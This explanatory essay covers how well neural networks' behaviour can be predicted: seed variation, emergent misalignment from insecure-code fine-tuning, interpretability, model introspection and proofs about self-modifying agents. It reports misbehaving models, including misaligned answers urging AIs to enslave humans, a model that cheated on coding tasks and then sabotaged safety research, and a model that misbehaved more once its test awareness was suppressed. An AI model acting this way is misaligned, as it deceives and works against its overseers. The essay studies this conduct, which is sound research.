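Ordinary test scores usually vary less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two of the largest, whose loss had spiked during training.

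The models agreed much less on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with different seeds scored about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a score of 0.5 means that two models give different answers 37.5% of the time, even if they are equally accurate.

Van der Wal's group also tried to predict which of the largest models would do badly, using statistics of their weights during training. The two bad runs began to look unusual long before their scores fell, but predictions were reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would have saved only about 16% of its training.

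### Narrow training that changed conduct broadly

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, and they generally expect this to change little beyond the task those examples cover. In February 2025, researchers released results that contradicted this expectation, and later published them in Nature as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

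The group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as intended. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they conflicted with human values, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In some answers it claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and in one it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

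A copy of GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers left out incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class on computer security. The effect therefore seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the code and not only on the code.

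Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, said in a podcast interview that he knew of no theory that had predicted it (80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*). His group had also described the experiment to some people without telling them the result, and they didn't expect it either. Evans called this a "little survey", so it can't show exactly how surprising the result was. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by a second research team, calls the people surveyed experts and says they found the result highly unexpected.

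Evans favours the explanation that training adjusts the personality of the assistant the model imitates. The text a model learns from contains many generally malicious characters but few who are kind and honest about everything except Python code, so a shift towards general malice may be the easier way to fit the new examples. Betley and colleagues cite some evidence for this. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model, which they labelled a "toxic persona", that became stronger after training on insecure code. Other groups raised or lowered misalignment by adding or subtracting such patterns.

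Not everyone accepts this account. The LessWrong post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning removed a filter, leaving a model that answers more like the people whose writing it learned from. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the cause unresolved because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

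A good explanation should also help people predict new cases, and the results so far are mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a failed attempt to rank training sets by the harm they would do. The score used for the ranking, computed on the model before fine-tuning, didn't place the two most harmful sets above a harmless comparison set.

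Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, they recorded

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 10% to 55% gives $\Delta=0.5$. The average for each model ranged from 0.565 to 0.001. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in larger models, but this comparison showed no clear relationship with size. (The lowest figure may say little about that model's character, since the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.)

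Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers could also differ in their behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that gave equally many misaligned answers to the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, $\Delta$ differed by more than 0.2 for at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. They used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so these results don't show how much of the difference is due to chance. Evans says that training the same model repeatedly on the same data produces different amounts of misalignment.

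The discovery has nevertheless made some later results less surprising. In the interview, Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then tried to sabotage safety research. Someone who knew of the insecure-code result could have identified the risk of sabotage in advance, but could not have predicted how often it would happen.

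### Do separate networks become alike inside?

Two networks can behave identically and still have very different weights. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the order of the weights but not the outputs, and even a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orderings. Researchers therefore test whether networks converge by comparing their *representations*, the patterns of internal activity that different inputs produce.

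In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they get better, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. One of their tests measures how often items that are close neighbours in one network are also close neighbours in another. Agreement between vision and language models rose as the language models improved, but only to about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They left open whether that score indicates strong or weak agreement.

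The PolyPythias models are a more direct test of what happens when only the seed changes. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple programs, called probes, to detect information such as parts of speech, names and topics in the models' internal activity. The probes did about equally well with every seed, and the information appeared at about the same stage of training. This suggests that the code and data largely determine what linguistic information a network acquires. The result doesn't show that the networks use the information in the same way.

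Networks trained from the same specification sometimes learn different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every training example fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a cruder rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that can swim does move", where the main auxiliary is "does" but the first is "can". On test sentences of this kind, most six-layer networks with the same design and training data followed the correct rule every time, while some never did.

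In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram emphasises such differences. He changed the rule of a three-colour cellular automaton one entry at a time, at random, and kept the helpful changes until the pattern lasted exactly 40 steps. Different sequences of changes produced rules that reached 40 steps in quite different ways, none of which looked designed. He got similar results with simplified relatives of neural networks, and concludes that nobody should expect a general account of how trained networks work. But his systems are tiny and have a single narrow goal, which many solutions can satisfy. A language model has to predict an enormous variety of text, which may leave fewer ways to do well.

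These experiments don't clearly favour Hänni or Byrnes. What people learn from one network often carries over to the next, but they still have to check which rule the new one follows.

The pattern resembles that of the evolution experiments, where populations were more alike in fitness than in their mutations. Networks are most alike in their loss, less alike in their abilities and least alike in their weights. Gradient descent, like selection, acts on results, and many different sets of weights can produce equally good results. The differences can matter later, as they did when bacteria were given a new food. For example, networks with nearly the same training loss may have completely different accuracy on 40-digit sums.

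Networks may also drift apart during training. Agreement between the PolyPythias models peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps and had fallen to about 0.5 by 10,000, where it stayed. But van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak arose because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, so it may not mean they had learned the same things.

The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 7,000 times as many. Training a model that size ten times would cost about ten times as much as training it once, so developers usually have only a single run to study.

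## What complete knowledge of the weights tells us

Someone who knows all of a network's weights can find its output for any one input by running it, but can't try every input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different prompts of ten tokens.

Someone who has computed a network's output from its weights may still not know why the network gave that output. In a long interaction, each reply becomes part of the next input, so they can't tell in advance which inputs will matter.

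Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it is computing. They have made the most progress with a network small enough to run on every input, so they only had to find out why it produces the outputs it does.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Sums wrap around as they would on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

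By our count, the network has about 226,000 weights. Nanda worked out that it uses them to turn numbers into angles. At frequency 14, one of five that the network relies on, the number $n$ becomes a rotation of $14n/113$ of a full turn. For 100, this is 12 full turns plus 44/113 of a turn, and for 50 it is 6 full turns plus 22/113. Together, the two rotations end at 66/113 of a turn. The number 37 ends at the same angle, because 100 + 50 is 37 + 113, and adding 113 to a number adds exactly 14 full turns.

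The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y.$$

It then gives every answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 37, scores 1. At frequency 14 alone, the wrong answers 29 and 45 score almost as high, at 0.998 each. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5, and 29 and 45 get about 1.4 each.

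Nanda's group checked this account by changing the network. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers kept only the neural activity that should not matter if their account is right, the network did worse than random guessing.

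### Progress before the jump

The network soon got all the training pairs right, but for thousands of passes through the data it did very poorly on pairs it hadn't seen. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda's group knew what the finished network computed, so they could look for the same computation in earlier versions. They deleted the five frequencies and measured how well the network still did on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the network was memorising and didn't use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, deleting them hurt performance more and more, although the ordinary loss stayed flat on both seen and unseen pairs. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with rotation. The jump came only after that, when weight decay, which keeps shrinking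 the weights during training, removed what remained of the memorised answers.

This explains the jump, but only in hindsight, since the measurement uses the five frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when a jump will happen.

Multiplication was harder to understand. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds their exponents, 2 and 4, and looks up the sixth power, which is 1 (8 is 1 modulo 7). The networks multiply by adding exponents on a circle, and their weights look orderly when the numbers are arranged by exponent. Researchers had all the weights from the start but, as with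 the diagonals of Hänni's cube, lacked a concept they needed to interpret them.

### How far this reaches in large models

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what the company's researchers could see inside its language models. Most single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each represent one concept. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case they had found about 3% at most.

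Identifying a model's features doesn't show how they work together. Anthropic's researchers developed *Circuit Tracing* to study this. It replaces some of a model's components with more readable ones trained to imitate them, then follows how one feature influences another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". The researchers estimated in 2025 that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. The readable components can also produce the right output in a different way from the originals, in which case the trace describes something the model doesn't do.

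Since Amodei's essay, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (July 2025) have extended circuit tracing to attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, which earlier traces had left unexplained. Five organisations have also worked together to replicate and extend the method (Neuronpedia). Amodei's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and these results are still a long way from that.

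In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that the neurons were never such a jumble. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He thinks many apparent jumbles are concepts that grew by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds.

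Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, also disputes Cammarata's view, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The 90% and 0.01% figures measure different things, much as knowing what nearly every word in a contract means is different from knowing what the contract commits you to.

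*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, bears more directly on whether the gap grows with the system. It reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single prediction must therefore cover many more parts in a large model, unless researchers find some regularity that lets them group neurons.

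There may be no such regularity to find. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, expects this to get worse: if a system is fully optimised and wastes nothing, the only correct explanation of it is the whole system. The addition network is a partial counterexample, since its 226,000 weights reduce to five frequencies and two identities. But addition has a short solution, and imitating everything people write probably doesn't. We think Gyges is probably right about complete explanations, but few people need one, because they want to know things like whether a model will lie to them.

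### Judging explanations by their forecasts

A convincing diagram of a network can be wrong, so a better test of understanding is whether we can use an explanation to predict something, such as the network's behaviour on new inputs or after somebody edits its weights or internal activity. These predictions should also be more accurate than forecasts made without looking inside the network, for instance from its past answers.

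The account of modular addition does well on this test. The deletions had the effects it implied, and it has also helped researchers predict how training would go. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that rotation replaces memorising because it achieves the same results with smaller weights, and that this advantage disappears when there are few enough examples to memorise. If so, a network that has already grokked should return to memorising when it trains further on a small enough set of examples, and it did. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) predicted that a network designed to leave little room for other ways of memorising would skip the long delay, and such networks did learn addition faster.

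In large models, most successful forecasts are about one feature at a time. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the "Texas" feature for "California", the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". When they turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Many other features have little effect when turned up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether it will have much effect, though it presents its results as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting.

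Other tests have been closer to practical use. In one, a team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, though they knew there was a flaw to find.

Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case in which behaviour alone would have misled people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in Anthropic's tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. The researchers measured how its internal activity differed between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activity during tests. In some tests the model then misbehaved more. This very crude method required no knowledge of the model's circuits, yet it corrected a forecast. Such results helped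 persuade Nanda's team to put less effort into complete explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing to pursue them, starting with small models.

### Asking the model

A model may be able to forecast its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as what the second letter of their answer would be if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would say "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". They fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on kinds of task not in those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

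The researchers also fine-tuned other models on the same facts. Llama 70B predicted itself about 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, and the other pairs of models showed the same pattern. If self-prediction relied only on the examples, a different model of similar ability should have done just as well, so Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some privileged access to facts about themselves.

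*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models differ in their training data and design, which could produce such an advantage without any introspection. It compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. On this view, models are better at predicting models that resemble them, which would explain why a model predicts itself best.

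In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Binder's models had privileged access, but note that the models may simply have been simulating their own answers. They are more sceptical that models can detect when researchers tamper with their internal activity. The four open models they tested often reported tampering when the prompt was unusual but nobody had tampered with them, so the models may only be noticing that something is odd.

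Someone who only wants a forecast doesn't need to know whether the model is introspecting or simulating itself, but a simulated answer saves no work, because the owner could run the model and read the real one. Self-prediction would be most valuable for long-run behaviour, which is hard to observe, but Binder's models had trouble predicting anything about long outputs such as stories. Models' explanations of their own behaviour can also be wrong. Gyges mentions that language models seem to add ordinary numbers by rotation, much as Nanda's network does, but that Claude describes carrying digits when asked how it got an answer.

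### Same picture, different insides

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can give all the right outputs and still be badly organised inside. Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture came from a tiny network that takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows what the network does on every possible input. One can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture.

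One of the bred networks draws a skull. Kumar's group used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, most neurons show simple, symmetrical patterns, and changing one weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained copy's neurons show irregular patchworks, and changing any of its weights only distorts the picture. Kumar's group calls such internals fractured, because one idea is scattered across separate pieces, and entangled, because unrelated things affect each other.

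They suspect that large language models have the same problem, but the evidence is weak. For instance, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. They concede that such failures become rarer in larger models, but think the disorder may persist undetected.

The copy's weights might also look orderly when viewed the right way, as those of the multiplication networks did. Kumar and colleagues answer that they tried another way of arranging the neurons' activity, and that moving the copy's weights in random directions still wrecked the skull. We find the second point more convincing because it doesn't depend on how anyone looks at the network. Some critics suggest the tangle may be useful in a way nobody understands yet. Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, called this implausible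 on a podcast, arguing that keeping separate things separate helps in so many fields (The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*).

We think a bigger weakness is that the copy learned from a single picture, so nothing in its training rewarded storing what skulls have in common. The bred network came from a long line of pictures that people chose to vary. The variety of a language model's training text may push the model towards more reusable structure. Gradient descent can find order, as it did in the addition network, and Kumar and colleagues don't deny this. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of encouraging such order that Stanley has since helped to develop. A second network learns the regularities in the first one's internal activity, and the first gets a better training score if its activity is easy to compress. Networks trained this way to draw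 a butterfly had much tidier internals. On division modulo 97, the fastest version grokked in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

The two skull networks give the same output for every input, so even a complete table of outputs wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. Their outputs differ only when someone changes the weights. This matters for prediction, whatever is true of language models.

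### When the weights keep changing

Most of these explanations describe a frozen copy of a network, and further training can make them false. After 1,000 passes, it was correct to say that the addition network memorised its examples. By 14,000 passes this was no longer true, although its answers on those examples had hardly changed. Further training can also reverse such a change, as it did in the networks that went back to memorising. The insecure-code experiment showed that even a little narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly.

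Researchers don't have to repeat their whole analysis after every update. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists several methods for "model diffing", which compare the features of two versions of a model to find out what changed. These methods should work well for a company that releases a new version every few months, but they would be much less useful for a system that updated its own weights every few minutes, if tracing a single prompt still took hours.

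A model's predictions of its own behaviour may keep up better with changes to the model. In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a self-predicting model to behave differently, without giving it new examples of self-prediction, and its predictions moved towards its new behaviour. But asking a model can hardly settle whether an update has made it dishonest, because a dishonest model could give a false answer.

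## What can be proved in advance about agents that rewrite themselves

People may not need to follow every update to a self-modifying system if they can prove beforehand that some property will survive all of them. Such a proof requires an invariant, like those used to show that certain Busy Beaver machines never halt.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of predicting a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that they did know how it searched possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to think it would play to win.

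That was an expectation, not a proof, and Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov the year before. But programmers can be certain of some things about how a chess program plays. If a program only picks from a correct list of legal moves, it will never make an illegal one, no matter how deeply it searches or what its opponent does.

Like Deep Blue's programmers, an agent that designs another agent or rewrites itself has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. This is the *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *New report*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Reasoning about successors under this restriction is called *Vingean reflection*. Similarly, chess players who decide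 to think for another minute can't know what they will think of, but they expect the extra thought to help.

### How far Yampolskiy's proof reaches

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the same reasoning into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence.
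3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The proof works only if step 1 means *all* of the decisions, because anyone can predict a brilliant player's move when only one move is legal. The proof also assumes that people predict by thinking, but the owner of Kimi's weights can compute its reply to a prompt before anyone else sees it, without being able to write that reply unaided.

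The larger limitation is that the proof covers only exact decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, and that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Unpredictability alone doesn't rule out a proof of safety. Someone who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still prove that they will all be legal. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, but he would first have to show that safety depends on the details nobody can predict.

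### A machine that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can rewrite all of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The agent starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and a *utility function*, which scores how well things go.

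The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than carrying on with the old one. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old software, including the searcher.

A machine that keeps its current program also keeps searching, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each switch "globally optimal", provided the axioms are consistent. We would add that the axioms must also be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the world incorrectly, and a machine that relied on them could prove that a disastrous rewrite was an improvement.

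Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this design, because the machine doesn't have to evaluate every possible program and can skip any rewrite it can't decide about. It also only needs to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may clearly be worth the short time the change takes, whatever the machine does afterwards.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it would never prove any. Its search for proofs is also extremely slow, for much the same reason that blind search through all possible proofs is slow. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this kind of search optimal in theory but not feasible in practice.

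AI systems now find proofs far faster than blind search would, as the recent Busy Beaver results show. Even so, practical successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the coding agents in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine* choose their rewrites by testing them instead of proving anything.

### The Löbian obstacle

Unlimited computing power would not remove every difficulty. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent much like a Gödel machine. A clever but untrusted component suggests an action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. People can see that this agent will never do worse than the default, as long as everything its formal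 system $T$ proves is true.

Suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design. The agent can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general argument:

1. Whatever the successor observes, it will either take its default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. If the successor has proved that an action is at least as good, then it is.
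3. So the successor will never do worse than its default.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but step 2 is a problem. If the successor uses the same formal system $T$ as the agent, the agent needs $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ that the successor might rely on, where $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ only if it can prove $\varphi$.

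Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. Then $T$ with the added axiom "$\varphi$ is false" can prove that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, since otherwise $\varphi$ would be true. But $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$ exactly when the added axiom causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

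*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove that its proof of a statement would guarantee the statement's truth only if it can already prove the statement. For the agent, this means that $T$ would already have to prove that *every* action open to the successor is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. A sensible system won't prove that, so the agent can't complete step 2 and can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, so called because their properties repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor.

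Giving the agent an extra axiom stating that whatever it proves is true would make the resulting system inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to show what can go wrong. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, its future self will either press it or have proved that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every later step, and nobody ever presses the button.

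An agent without the extra axiom can't trust its future self in this way, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore prevents a real mistake, which a good solution must not reintroduce.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy is for each agent to use a stronger formal system than its successor. Let $T_0$ be the standard axioms of set theory. $T_1$ adds the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ adds the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

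Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because each successor has to reason from weaker assumptions than its predecessor. Two agents also could never trust each other's proofs in this way, because each would need the stronger system. A designer could start with $T_n$ for $n=10^{100}$ instead of seven, so that the agent would never run out in practice, but both problems would remain.

A more promising result, which Fallenstein and Soares build on, gives an endless sequence of systems in which each one trusts the *next*, so agents can keep approving successors indefinitely. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$ holds", where a computer can check $\psi(\ell)$ for any particular $\ell$. If the environment is computable, $\psi(\ell)$ could be "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world".

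Many invariants state that a property holds at every step, so a violation at any one step would show that the invariant is false. A promise that someone will eventually press a button is different, because no finite amount of waiting can show that it is false. An agent may therefore be able to prove that none of its successors will ever do a certain thing, without knowing what they will do instead.

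Other researchers have changed the logic. The agents in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) have consistent beliefs supported by strong evidence, but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the rules for such agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes another solution, in which agents reason about what they are entitled to assert. An agent that avoids Löb's theorem still needs some positive reason to trust its successor.

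In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for such a reason in agents that maximise expected utility. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If only its outward behaviour affects its utility, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour. But this agent works out in advance everything it will ever do, which the Vingean principle rules out for realistic agents.

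The main theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. The agent knows that it will follow the same decision rule later, but not which actions the rule will select. It can't do better by modifying itself now to force a particular response later, because it expects to choose the best response anyway when the time comes.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. A modification may change only one future response and may not force further modifications. The agent's choices at different times must also fit together well. The most demanding assumption is that the agent values its future best choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They admit that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, and they call their results sketches.

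*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, examines what happens if this estimate is slightly wrong. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the estimate carries through the proof without growing, so a self-modification could look better than every alternative by up to $\varepsilon$. The agent would still have to learn to shrink the error towards zero for all possible modifications.

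These theorems show that an agent has no incentive to change itself. They are less useful for predicting an agent with limited computing power, which would have good reasons to rewrite its code, for instance to make it faster.

### Would an agent keep its goal?

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will generally try to preserve their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is true. In the paper's main example, an agent receives rewards for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum value, 1.

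Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose each step counts 1% less than the one before, so that a steady utility of $u$ per step is worth $u/(1-0.99)=100u$ in total. If the agent keeps its goal, it will earn 0.6 per step. If it changes the goal, it will stop trying to win and earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would then compare the options as follows:

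| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have then | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | by its present utility function, assuming it will go on acting as now | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | by its present utility function, allowing for how it will act after the change | 60 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

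Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The theorem assumes that self-modification affects the utility function and the agent's beliefs about the environment only through the agent's actions, and that the agent knows what each modification would do.

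The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an optimal agent is considering a new policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting the policy would lower its expected utility, and it won't do so. It therefore adopts only policies that act optimally in its next situation, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

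This is an invariant for an agent that may rewrite itself indefinitely. It lets the agent adopt faster code, for example, if the new code acts just as well. But it covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a policy may be terrible in situations that should never arise. It also requires perfect optimisation, and a real agent could misjudge a bad successor and adopt it.

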